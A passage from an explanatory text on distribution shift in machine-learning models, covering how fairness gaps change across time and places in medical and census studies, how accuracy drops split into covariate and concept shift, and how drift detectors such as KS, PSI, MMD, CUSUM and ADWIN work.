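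All three models became less accurate over the ten years. Accuracy for men fell further behind accuracy for women on every outcome. Results by race were more mixed. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and the gap grew. The model had started out 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the steeper decline would have closed that lead before opening a gap against them. In the readmission model, the gaps by race stayed stable even though its overall performance changed the most. A lender would see the same pattern if the rare profile became equally more common in both groups.

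Calibration gaps did not follow accuracy gaps. Davis and colleagues measured calibration by the average distance between predicted and observed risk. In the pneumonia model, this distance stayed about the same for women and grew for men, so the calibration gap narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. Checking only calibration would have suggested that the model was becoming fairer, although predictions had not improved for either group. Calibration gaps by race were generally stable, but rose in 2023 in the pneumonia and readmission models.

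#### What updating did

Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever a drift detector signalled that calibration across all patients had worsened. The updates used recent data to adjust the models' risk scores but did not retrain the underlying forests. The table compares the updated models with the originals.

| Outcome | Updates | Overall performance | Accuracy gap between women and men |
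|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored | Grew less than without updates |
| Readmission | 6 | Calibration and accuracy both restored | Returned to near its original size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored | No clear effect |

The paper is inconsistent about the last entry. Its statistical tests detected no effect of updating on the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between the sexes, but its discussion section reports some improvement from the updates. The updates improved the model for both racial groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

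Updating a model sometimes left a larger gap than not updating it. Updates improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, which undid the earlier narrowing of the gap between them. In later years, the updated model was better calibrated but had a wider calibration gap by sex than the original. Men accounted for about 91% of the operations, and Davis and colleagues suggest that updates based on the whole population mainly benefited men.

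The original readmission model's true positive rate had risen over time, but updating the model pushed the rate below its initial level. This is probably because readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the updates lowered the predicted risks. With the cut-off fixed at 8.8%, the updated model flagged fewer patients, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed readmissions.

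The study did not separate covariate shift from concept shift, but its patient data suggest that both occurred. The share of patients with heart failure rose from 9.9% in 2013 to 12.3% in the following decade, and the share with kidney failure rose from 11.5% to 14.6%. Readmissions fell, even though sicker patients would normally return to hospital more often. Changes in other inputs could explain part of the fall, since the later patients were also somewhat younger and smoked less, but care itself may have changed.

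Davis and colleagues call their work exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. The results for women are less precise because each quarter included far fewer women than men.

### Moving a model to another place

Differences between places can be larger than changes over time. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information, using 12,024 cases from 17 clinics in two US states. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same clinics and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

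Small groups can produce large gaps by chance, especially when researchers report only the difference between the best and worst group. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because the American test set was about the same size and gave a gap of only 1 point. An audit of the model in the United States would have found little disparity between groups.

In the study's other case, researchers trained a model on 17,641 patients from a Boston hospital's general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients in the same hospital's specialised heart units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7 points.

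The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and the heart units, but patients aged 45 to 64 did worse than others in the general units and better than others in the heart units. A report that gave only the size of the gap would not have shown this reversal.

Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the intensive care model to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. The adjustment cut the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, the gap rose to 11.4 points, so patients there would have been better off without the adjustment.

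#### Chest X-rays from several countries

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models predicted one of three conditions or the absence of any finding. The researchers measured how often the models missed illness in each group.

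Models that performed well overall in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but fairness carried over less consistently. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient attribute, such as age or race. In five, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps were weakly related. The correlation between gaps in Boston and elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age to −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

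One model was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding. At Stanford, it wrongly labelled ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points between the sexes.

For this reason, choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital is a poor way to prepare for a new one. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a model using only data from the original hospital. They got smaller gaps elsewhere by picking models whose internal representations of X-rays contained the least information about the patient's age, sex or race. Such models may rely less on links between groups and diseases that hold in one hospital but not in another. The advantage was an average over 42 settings, so it does not guarantee a small gap in any particular hospital.

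#### The role of the cut-off

A model can serve two groups differently even if it ranks patients equally well in both. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, testing 117 chest X-ray models built on nine image-processing systems in two US hospitals. For each racial group, they measured how reliably a model scored X-rays with a finding higher than those without it. They found no significant racial difference on this measure in either hospital.

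The results were different for false positive rates, because each model applied one cut-off to everyone. The racial difference was significant for 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, it was significant for 54 models, with a median of 6. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, as one would expect if their scores were lower overall.

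The same thing may explain some of the gaps in veterans' hospitals. At the start of that study, Davis and colleagues found no clear difference by race or sex in how well the models ranked patients, but they did find differences in accuracy at the shared cut-off. When a group's scores are close to a cut-off, a modest change in its patients can move many of them across it, even if the model can still tell sick patients from healthy ones as well as before.

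Lotfinia and colleagues took their training and test data from the same hospitals, so their results do not show how a model behaves in a hospital outside its training data. They also did not test whether a separate cut-off for each group would remove the differences without causing other problems.

#### US states and census years

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared shifts between places with shifts over time. The title refers to Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US survey that had appeared in more than 300 papers on fairness. They built replacement datasets from newer census surveys, covering every US state from 2014 to 2018. In one task, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

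When Ding and colleagues trained this model in one state and tested it in the others, accuracy and the demographic parity gap by race could each rise or fall. They also adjusted the cut-off for each group so that some models satisfied demographic parity in the state where they were trained. Cut-offs chosen for one state's mix of inputs need not produce parity in another, and many of these models no longer satisfied it elsewhere.

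Time had less effect. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its demographic parity gap stayed almost constant. The same was true of models that Ding and colleagues had adjusted to reduce the gap. This is consistent with the growing gaps in veterans' hospitals, because that study covered a longer period and measured accuracy and calibration instead of selection rates. Ding and colleagues left open why fairness was more stable over time than across states.

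They also found that the choice of outcome strongly affects the results. In 1994, 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A standard model trained on Adult is 85% accurate overall, but about 91% accurate for Black people and 93% for women, because it can predict a low income for nearly all of them and usually be right. As with women in the veterans' hospitals, high accuracy partly reflects how rare the outcome is.

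That also makes another of their comparisons hard to interpret. A model trained on 2018 data had a 14.8-point gap in true positive rates between White and Black people, compared with 11.5 points for one trained on 1994 data. Ding and colleagues conclude that more data and time do not automatically reduce disparities. But $50,000 was worth much less in 2018 than in 1994, so the two models were predicting different things.

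### How much of this is covariate shift?

Schrouff and colleagues designed tests to find out which parts of the data had changed. For example, to test whether the mix of skin conditions differed, they reweighted the American and Colombian cases to match on age and sex, so any remaining difference could not come from those two factors. They then matched the cases on condition as well and compared the photographs.

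The demographics, labels and inputs had all shifted. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 rather than 40. Three conditions differed in frequency even after matching for age and sex. The photographs also differed, partly in their number per case. Among women over 65 with one common type of growth, the median was three in the United States and five in Colombia.

Such a compound shift probably changes P(Y|X) as well. Suppose a spot could be either of two conditions, and one of them is more common in Colombia than in the United States. The same photograph is then more likely to show that condition in Colombia, but the model would still give the answer it learned from American data.

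The move between intensive care units was closer to covariate shift. The tests detected changes in patients' age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. After accounting for these, they detected no significant change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in how often patients stayed more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this does not prove stability, because the tests can miss changes when there are few cases. The records also lacked each patient's reason for admission, which probably influenced all the other variables.

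Yang and colleagues found that X-ray datasets differed significantly in both the images and the frequency of disease. These findings are compatible with both covariate shift and concept shift. Telling the two apart would require comparing how often similar images show disease in each place.

#### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They used five tabular datasets (data in rows and columns) on census outcomes, taxi trips and traffic accidents, and examined 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In the introduction, they attribute 80% of these drops mainly to concept shift, but in the detailed results, concept shift caused more than half of the drop in 87% of pairs.

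To split each drop, they used a method that compares the source and target only on inputs that occur in both. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, explains the reason: there is no way to compare outcomes for a type of person who appears in only one dataset. The method constructs a shared population in which each input's frequency is proportional to:

P_source(x) × P_target(x) / (P_source(x) + P_target(x))

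An input is common in this population only if it is reasonably common in both datasets. In practice, analysts train a classifier to predict which dataset a case came from, and give the most weight to cases whose source it predicts with low confidence.

For the lender, suppose the rare profile's share rises from 12% to 40% and a recession raises its error rate from 25% to 30%. The overall error rate then rises from 7.4% to 15%. In the shared population, about 21% of applicants have the rare profile. The calculation moves from source to target in three steps:

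| Step | Error rate after the step | Change (points) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to shared population, old error rates | 9.1% | +1.7 | Inputs |
| Switch to the new error rates | 10.1% | +1.0 | Concept shift |
| Shared population to target | 15.0% | +4.9 | Inputs |

Measured on the shared population, concept shift accounts for 1.0 of the 7.6 points, or 14%. Singh and colleagues' simpler split, introduced earlier, uses the target's mix of applicants and puts the figure at 2.0 points, or 26%. Both answers are valid, but they measure the recession's effect on different populations, so the percentage of a drop attributed to concept shift depends on the method. If the recession had affected the common profile instead, the shared population would have produced the larger of the two estimates.

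*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the related criticism that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the source and target inputs do not fully overlap. It proposes a replacement definition that analysts can estimate from data.

Liu and colleagues' figures are still lopsided enough to suggest that concept shift is common in this kind of data. They chose the following examples to show a range of shifts:

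| Data | Change | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
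| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the shift in the last row by resampling Californians by age, because they found so few natural shifts dominated by changes in inputs. Among the natural shifts, changes in inputs were prominent only in the comparison over time.

The 80% figure comes from pairs selected for large drops in accuracy, so it does not describe all shifts. It also concerns overall accuracy, not gaps between groups. Singh and colleagues developed a test to find harm that an overall figure hides. It looks for any sufficiently large subgroup for which the model's performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount. The test checks separately for harm from new inputs and from concept shift, since these may affect different people and need different remedies.

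#### Missing information

Much of the concept shift in tabular data may come from missing inputs. The original income model for California did not include how well people spoke English, which matters less for earnings in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added this information, the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The improvement came from better inputs rather than any change in Puerto Rico's economy, and the lender would improve its inputs in the same way if it recorded savings as well as income.

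Liu and colleagues suggest that concept shift is less common with images and text, because a photograph or sentence usually contains most of what someone needs to label it. A picture of a cat, for example, shows a cat in any country. They did not test this, because all their data were tabular. Yang and colleagues found that overall performance carried over well between hospitals, which fits this suggestion. In Liu and colleagues' data, accuracy in the source predicted accuracy in the target well when mainly the inputs changed, but poorly under strong concept shift.

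Medical images are a less clear case of covariate shift than photos of cats, because an X-ray or a photo of skin often leaves the diagnosis uncertain. Even when a model's overall performance held up on new data, the performance gaps between groups often changed.

A later comparison, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), tested two models on nine tabular datasets: XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. Both were more accurate on the datasets with covariate shift than on those with concept shift. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the kind of shift may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

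#### Differences between groups in the same place

Liu and colleagues also examined five datasets often used in fairness research, including Adult and COMPAS. They trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. It did almost as well as the best model trained on the smaller group. This suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes was similar enough across groups for one model to predict well for both.

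The comparison counted only right and wrong predictions, so it could miss differences between groups that don't change the prediction. If 60% of applicants with a given profile repay in one group and 90% do in another, the best prediction for both is that they will repay, and a model trained on either group would make the same decisions. A lender that uses the scores to set interest rates would need to know about the difference in repayment rates.

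### Where the evidence comes from

Most studies that measure gaps between groups under real shifts concern medicine, and most of their data are American. Davis and colleagues studied US veterans, and Ding and colleagues describe their data as entirely US-centric. Yang and colleagues included hospitals in Spain and Vietnam, but only their two largest US datasets recorded race, so their results on race at new hospitals come from the United States.

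Even in medicine, few researchers check whether accuracy gaps between groups change in a new setting. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested their models on data from another centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared groups of mothers, and five found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points. *KAISEN* tracks gaps over time, but describes that part of the work as only an initial probe.

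Outside medicine, researchers have mostly used public survey data. Predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 uses inputs similar to those in a lending decision, but no bank makes that prediction to decide on a loan. None of these studies follows a model that a lender or employer actually used, and such a model's decisions would also affect which outcomes anyone could observe.

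## What can drift detection tools establish?

The researchers above could measure errors because their records already contained the outcomes, but a lender may wait years to learn who repays. Until then, it can only compare the inputs and predictions for recent applicants with those in its source data, which is what drift detectors do.

Most drift detectors are hypothesis tests. They calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the old and new data come from the same distribution. A p-value below a chosen threshold, usually 5%, triggers an alarm. At that threshold, about 5% of comparisons trigger an alarm even when nothing has changed.

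The examples below reuse the advertising campaign aimed at group B, which raises the rare profile's share from 20% to 50% in that group and from 12% to 18% among all applicants.

### Comparing old data with new

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one input at a time. For each possible value of an input such as income, it takes the share of old cases at or below that value and the same share of new cases. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two:

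D = max |F_source(x) − F_target(x)|

A lender that tests 20 unrelated inputs at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, so here an alarm requires a p-value below 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less but makes real changes harder to detect.

Testing each input separately also misses changes in how inputs combine. Suppose half of all applicants are salaried, and they are the only ones with a long credit history. If the two traits later become unrelated while each input's own distribution stays the same, a quarter of applicants will be salaried with a short credit history, a combination that never occurred before.

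Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call the most widely used measure of its kind. Analysts sort an input, or the model's predicted risk, into bins and calculate:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of source cases in bin j, and pⱼ is the share of target cases. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use these cut-offs without reference to the rate of false alarms or missed changes. The index is also infinite if a bin is empty in one dataset but not in the other. For the lender's two profiles, it is:

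(0.82 − 0.88) × ln(0.82/0.88) + (0.18 − 0.12) × ln(0.18/0.12) ≈ 0.03

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all inputs together. It uses a function called a kernel, which scores how similar two cases are, and calculates:

MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between source and target

If the two distributions are the same, cases are as similar across the datasets as within them, and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, any difference between the distributions, including a change in how inputs combine, makes the result positive. To get a p-value, analysts repeatedly pool the old and new cases, split them at random, and count how often the result is at least as large as the one from the original datasets.

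MMD's drawback is computing time. It compares every pair of cases, so doubling the data quadruples the number of pairs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the data into small batches and comparing those instead.

Another approach is to train a classifier on half of each dataset to tell old cases from new ones, then test it on the other half. If its accuracy is clearly above chance, the datasets differ. For the lender, the best classifier labels everyone with the rare profile as new and everyone else as old. With equal numbers of old and new applicants, it is right 53% of the time.

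The classifier's probabilities also give the importance weights. An applicant with the rare profile has a 60% chance of being new, which is odds of 1.5, the same as the importance weight of 0.18/0.12. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) uses such ratios to measure several kinds of shift on the same scale. Its test for a change in the inputs doesn't require outcomes, but its tests for label shift and concept shift do.

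Analysts can also run the deployed model on both datasets and compare its outputs, using KS tests on the scores or a chi-squared test on the predicted categories. This reduces an image with thousands of pixels to a few numbers, but it misses any change in the inputs that leaves the overall distribution of outputs the same.

These comparisons cannot detect concept shift that occurs by itself unless they include outcomes, because the inputs and predictions can stay exactly the same.

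### Monitoring a stream of cases

A lender that ran a drift test at the 5% significance level every week would average 2.6 false alarms a year if no drift occurred. Continuous detectors instead update with each new case, and their users choose a threshold that balances false alarms against delay in detecting drift.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend methods of this kind for monitoring medical models. CUSUM keeps a running score that rises when values are higher than normal and never falls below zero:

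Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m)

Here xₜ is the latest value, and m lies between the normal average and the average the user wants to detect. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose the lender watches for the rare profile in group B. It adds 2 points for each applicant who has it and subtracts 1 for each who doesn't, which is the formula with m = 1/3, multiplied by three. Starting from a score of zero, the averages are:

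| Threshold | Applicants before a false alarm, if 20% have the rare profile | Applicants before detection, if 50% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 8 |
| 10 | 658 | 18 |
| 15 | about 6,400 | 28 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 makes false alarms about ten times rarer but requires waiting for ten more applicants from group B. Group B makes up a fifth of all applicants, so waiting for 28 of them means waiting for about 140 applicants overall.

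To design this chart, the lender had to know the normal rate and choose the size of change to look for. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it signals a change and drops the older part. In its basic version, for values between 0 and 1, the limit is:

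√[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ cases, n is their total, and δ controls the rate of false alarms. With δ at 5% and parts of equal size, ADWIN would need about 110 group B applicants in each part to detect the jump from 20% to 50%. To detect the rise from 12% to 18% among all applicants, it would need about 3,700 in each part. A smaller δ would reduce false alarms but require more cases.

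Feng and colleagues warn that traditional control charts can produce too many false alarms, or miss real changes, when a model has many inputs. They also suggest predicting the normal seasonal value and monitoring only departures from it, because seasonal patterns can look like drift.

### Which tests detect the most?

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object or animal). They altered the new images by adding noise, rotating or enlarging them, removing examples of one class, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the share of affected images from 10% to 100% and the number of new images from 10 to 10,000. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the alterations.

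| Method | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed pictures | 43% | 61% | not run |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Chi-squared test on predicted categories | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier separating old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

"Failing Loudly" (Rabanser et al., 2019) found that separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each dimension detected shift about as well as the multivariate maximum mean discrepancy test, even though the Bonferroni correction makes each separate test more conservative. The best method used the scores of the classifier already deployed, so it needed no new model. Even so, it detected the weakest noise in only 10% of trials with 10,000 images.

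Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of this experiment and got detection rates within 3 to 5 percentage points of the originals on average. They then took a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and added an artificial outcome whose relation to the inputs changed partway through. Because their tests included this outcome, the tests could detect concept shift. KS tests on each column raised alarms everywhere, even before the change. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to columns that act like row identifiers and to their use of the first rows of each batch instead of a random sample.

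A fast approximation of MMD did much better. When the change was strong, it detected 80% of the affected batches with a false alarm rate of 3%. It was unreliable when the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes. Its threshold came from batches collected before the change, and a company could set one this way only if it had a period it knew to be stable.

The ranking also depends on the data. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs and simulated shifts in which the new patients all came from one part of the original population. Methods that look for unusual individual images don't work on these shifts. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* that every new image resembles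 some of the old ones, and only the proportions have changed.

In the 2024 study, the classifier trained to separate old from new images was the best detector overall. With 500 training images, it detected every shift towards lower-quality images or towards patients with other illnesses. The classifier in *Failing Loudly* also improved quickly with more data, so the two studies' rankings of detectors conflict less than they appear to.

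A shift towards patients of one sex was much harder to detect. The classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect it 79% of the time, and the other tests failed. But the medical model identified 66% of cases needing referral among both men and women, so this shift would have had little effect on its accuracy. Across ethnic groups, that share ranged from 50% to 79%. Shifts towards ethnic groups that were rare in the original data were easy to detect, but a shift towards the Latin American majority was harder.

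### Real changes in seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for shifts in the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards in seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. They trained a neural network to predict from 91 inputs whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. After testing several detectors on artificial shifts, they chose to apply maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the network's outputs.

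| Change | Detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly at younger ages |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| From academic to community hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP tests (a marker of heart failure) at one hospital | Yes |
| Fewer D-dimer tests (a marker of blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes |
| Patients of one sex | No |
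| A more sensitive troponin test (a marker of heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| The COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| The first COVID-19 wave, in April 2020 | Yes |

The last two rows differ because they compare different periods. The researchers detected the first wave only when they moved a 14-day window through the data. The changes in BNP and D-dimer testing took place in 2015 and 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first.

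The lack of an alarm after the hospitals upgraded their troponin test in February 2015 suggests that the network's predicted risks kept a similar distribution. But a detector that uses only outputs can't show whether the troponin readings changed or whether the same predictions became less accurate.

Subasri and colleagues used the outcomes to check whether the shifts they had detected were harmful. Their main measure was the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. After the fall in BNP tests, this probability dropped by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with mental or neurodevelopmental disorders. After the fall in D-dimer tests, it dropped by 0.16 for digestive diseases, 0.11 for tumours and 0.09 for circulatory diseases. For respiratory diseases, it dropped by 0.12 after both changes.

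These are large losses on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But the stated margins of error reflect only five training runs from different random starting points, so the figures for diagnoses with few patients may be less certain than they appear.

Moving the model from community to academic hospitals had mixed effects. One performance measure fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and rose by 0.07 for younger patients. Another measure, which gives more weight to how many of the patients flagged as high-risk actually die, fell by 0.26 for the younger patients, so whether the shift made the model worse for them depends on the measure used.

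### Why an alarm does not mean harm

A drift test measures only how much the inputs or outputs have changed, and some changes reduce errors. If the rare profile's share of group B fell from 20% to 2%, the stability index within the group would be 0.45, well into the "substantial" range, even though the group's error rate would fall from 9% to 5.4%.

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts too. They split photographs of objects by camera angle, treating those from one half of a full turn as the old data and the rest as the new. The tests detected a difference, but a classifier trained on the old angles was just as accurate on the new ones. The tests even detected a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, where the handwritten sixes slant slightly differently.

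Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for treating changes in data and losses in performance as separate questions. Their test for a loss checks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance the user sets in advance, and it normally requires outcomes from the new period. Estimating harm without those outcomes requires further assumptions.

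#### Too much data, or too little

With enough data, a significance test detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but the stability index is only 0.0001. If the lender had 10,000 applicants in each period and the rare profile's share rose from 12% to 13%, the p-value would be about 3%, but the overall error rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

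With little data, the same tests can miss serious changes. Suppose the lender tests only 100 new applicants after the campaign and compares them with a precisely known source share of 12%. It would detect the rise to 18% only about a third of the time, even though group B's error rate has increased from 9% to 15%.

The fixed cut-offs for the stability index have the reverse problem. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, find that they call for rebuilding a model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones. When nothing has changed, the index for k bins still averages roughly:

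(k − 1) × (1/n_source + 1/n_target)

With ten bins, 100 recent applicants and a very large source sample, the index averages 0.09 by chance and exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time. With two bins and 10,000 applicants in each period, it would exceed 0.0008 by chance only 5% of the time. In that case, the campaign's 0.03 is clearly a real change, though it is far below the customary cut-off of 0.1.

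Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size instead, which divides the change in each bin's share by the standard deviation of membership in that bin and averages the results over the bins. They treat values above 0.1 as practically important. The bank's half-point change scores 0.01 and the lender's campaign scores 0.18, so this measure would have raised an alarm for the campaign, which the stability index did not. It measures only the size of the change, so it would also raise an alarm for an equally large shift that reduced errors.

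### Testing within groups

Pooling both groups hides most of the campaign's effect, because group A makes up 80% of applicants and has not changed. The table shows how the main measures differ when the lender looks at group B alone. For MMD, the kernel equals 1 for two applicants with the same profile and 0 otherwise. The figures in the last row hold if, as before, the lender approves only the common profile.

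| Measure | All applicants | Group B only |
|---|---|---|
| Rare profile's share | 12% to 18% | 20% to 50% |
| KS statistic | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Stability index | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| MMD² | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of a classifier separating old from new | 53% | 65% |
| Approval rate | 88% to 82% | 80% to 50% |

By the usual cut-offs, the pooled index of 0.03 is too low to cause concern, but the index within group B is high enough to count as a substantial change. The campaign also widened the gap in error rates from 2 points to 8. A lender monitoring only the pooled index would have no reason to investigate that gap.

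More data would solve this problem for a significance test, unless the groups move in opposite directions and the changes cancel out. Suppose the rare profile's share rises to 50% in group B and falls from 10% to 2.5% in group A. Its share of all applicants stays at exactly 12%, so the pooled index is zero and no test on the pooled profiles or approvals could detect the change. The overall error rate also stays at 7.4%, although it is now 15% in group B and 5.5% in group A.

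MMD or a classifier test would also detect this change if group membership were added to its inputs, because the joint distribution of group and profile has shifted. But an alarm would not show which group had changed, so the lender would still have to examine each group.

Testing each group separately can detect a change more often than a pooled test, even though the samples are smaller. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 new applicants would be from group B. Testing those 20 alone would detect the change about 75% of the time, even after correcting for testing both groups, compared with about a third of the time for the pooled test. The change within the group is large enough to make up for the smaller sample.

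That advantage disappears as groups get smaller or more numerous. With only five applicants from the affected group, the detection rate would be 19%. If the lender tested 20 groups, such as combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, the Bonferroni correction would cut the rate for a group of 20 applicants from 75% to 41%. Without the correction, false alarms would become common. Waiting for more applicants would raise the detection rate, but the model would keep making the extra errors in the meantime.

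The lender also needs to know who belongs to each group. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that credit models are usually not allowed to use race or gender, so the lender may have to collect this information separately. Even then, it can test only the groups it has defined. In medical imaging, Koch and colleagues point out that hospitals often do not record the attributes that matter, or do not know what they are. If the lender finds that group B's applicants have changed, it still has to check whether the model now makes more mistakes about them.

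## Can harm be found before the true outcomes are known?

Suppose the lender notices that half of group B's recent applicants have the rare profile, up from 20%, and that it now approves 50% of the group instead of 80%. None of these applicants has had time to repay or default. The table gives four possible explanations, with results shown as shares of all group B applicants.

| What happened | Would repay | Good applicants refused | Bad applicants approved | Error rate |
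|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign attracted more people with the rare profile (covariate shift) | 60% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 15% |
| The same campaign, and a recession raised defaults in the common profile from 5% to 20% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Fewer applicants can repay, but repayers and defaulters look as they did before (label shift) | 40% | 2.5% | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| A software fault erased the credit histories of 30% of the group, all with the common profile | 81% | 33.5% | 2.5% | 36% |

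The lender's records and predictions are the same in all four cases, so a monitor that uses only those gives the same reading in each. To estimate the error rate, the lender has to assume something about what changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that working out a model's accuracy on new data without outcomes is in general as hard as finding the best possible model for those data. Every method for doing so therefore relies on an assumption, which its designers may not state.

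Even a correct error rate doesn't show which kind of mistake the lender mostly makes. The first and third explanations give almost the same rate, but in one the lender mostly refuses applicants who would repay, and in the other it mostly approves applicants who wouldn't.

### Reversing the outcomes of real loans

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated the limit on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The study fitted a logistic regression to loans from 2008 and used it to score loans from the next ten years. It then compared each year with 2008 on four measures: the stability indexes of the inputs and the scores, and two measures of prediction confidence.

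Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, rising from 3% of them in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards, and left the inputs unchanged. This changed none of the four measures in any year. In another version, Solozobov added random noise to income and two other inputs, and reversing outcomes again made no difference. For 2013, the stability index of the scores was 1.03 without noise and 1.21 with it, whether or not outcomes were reversed.

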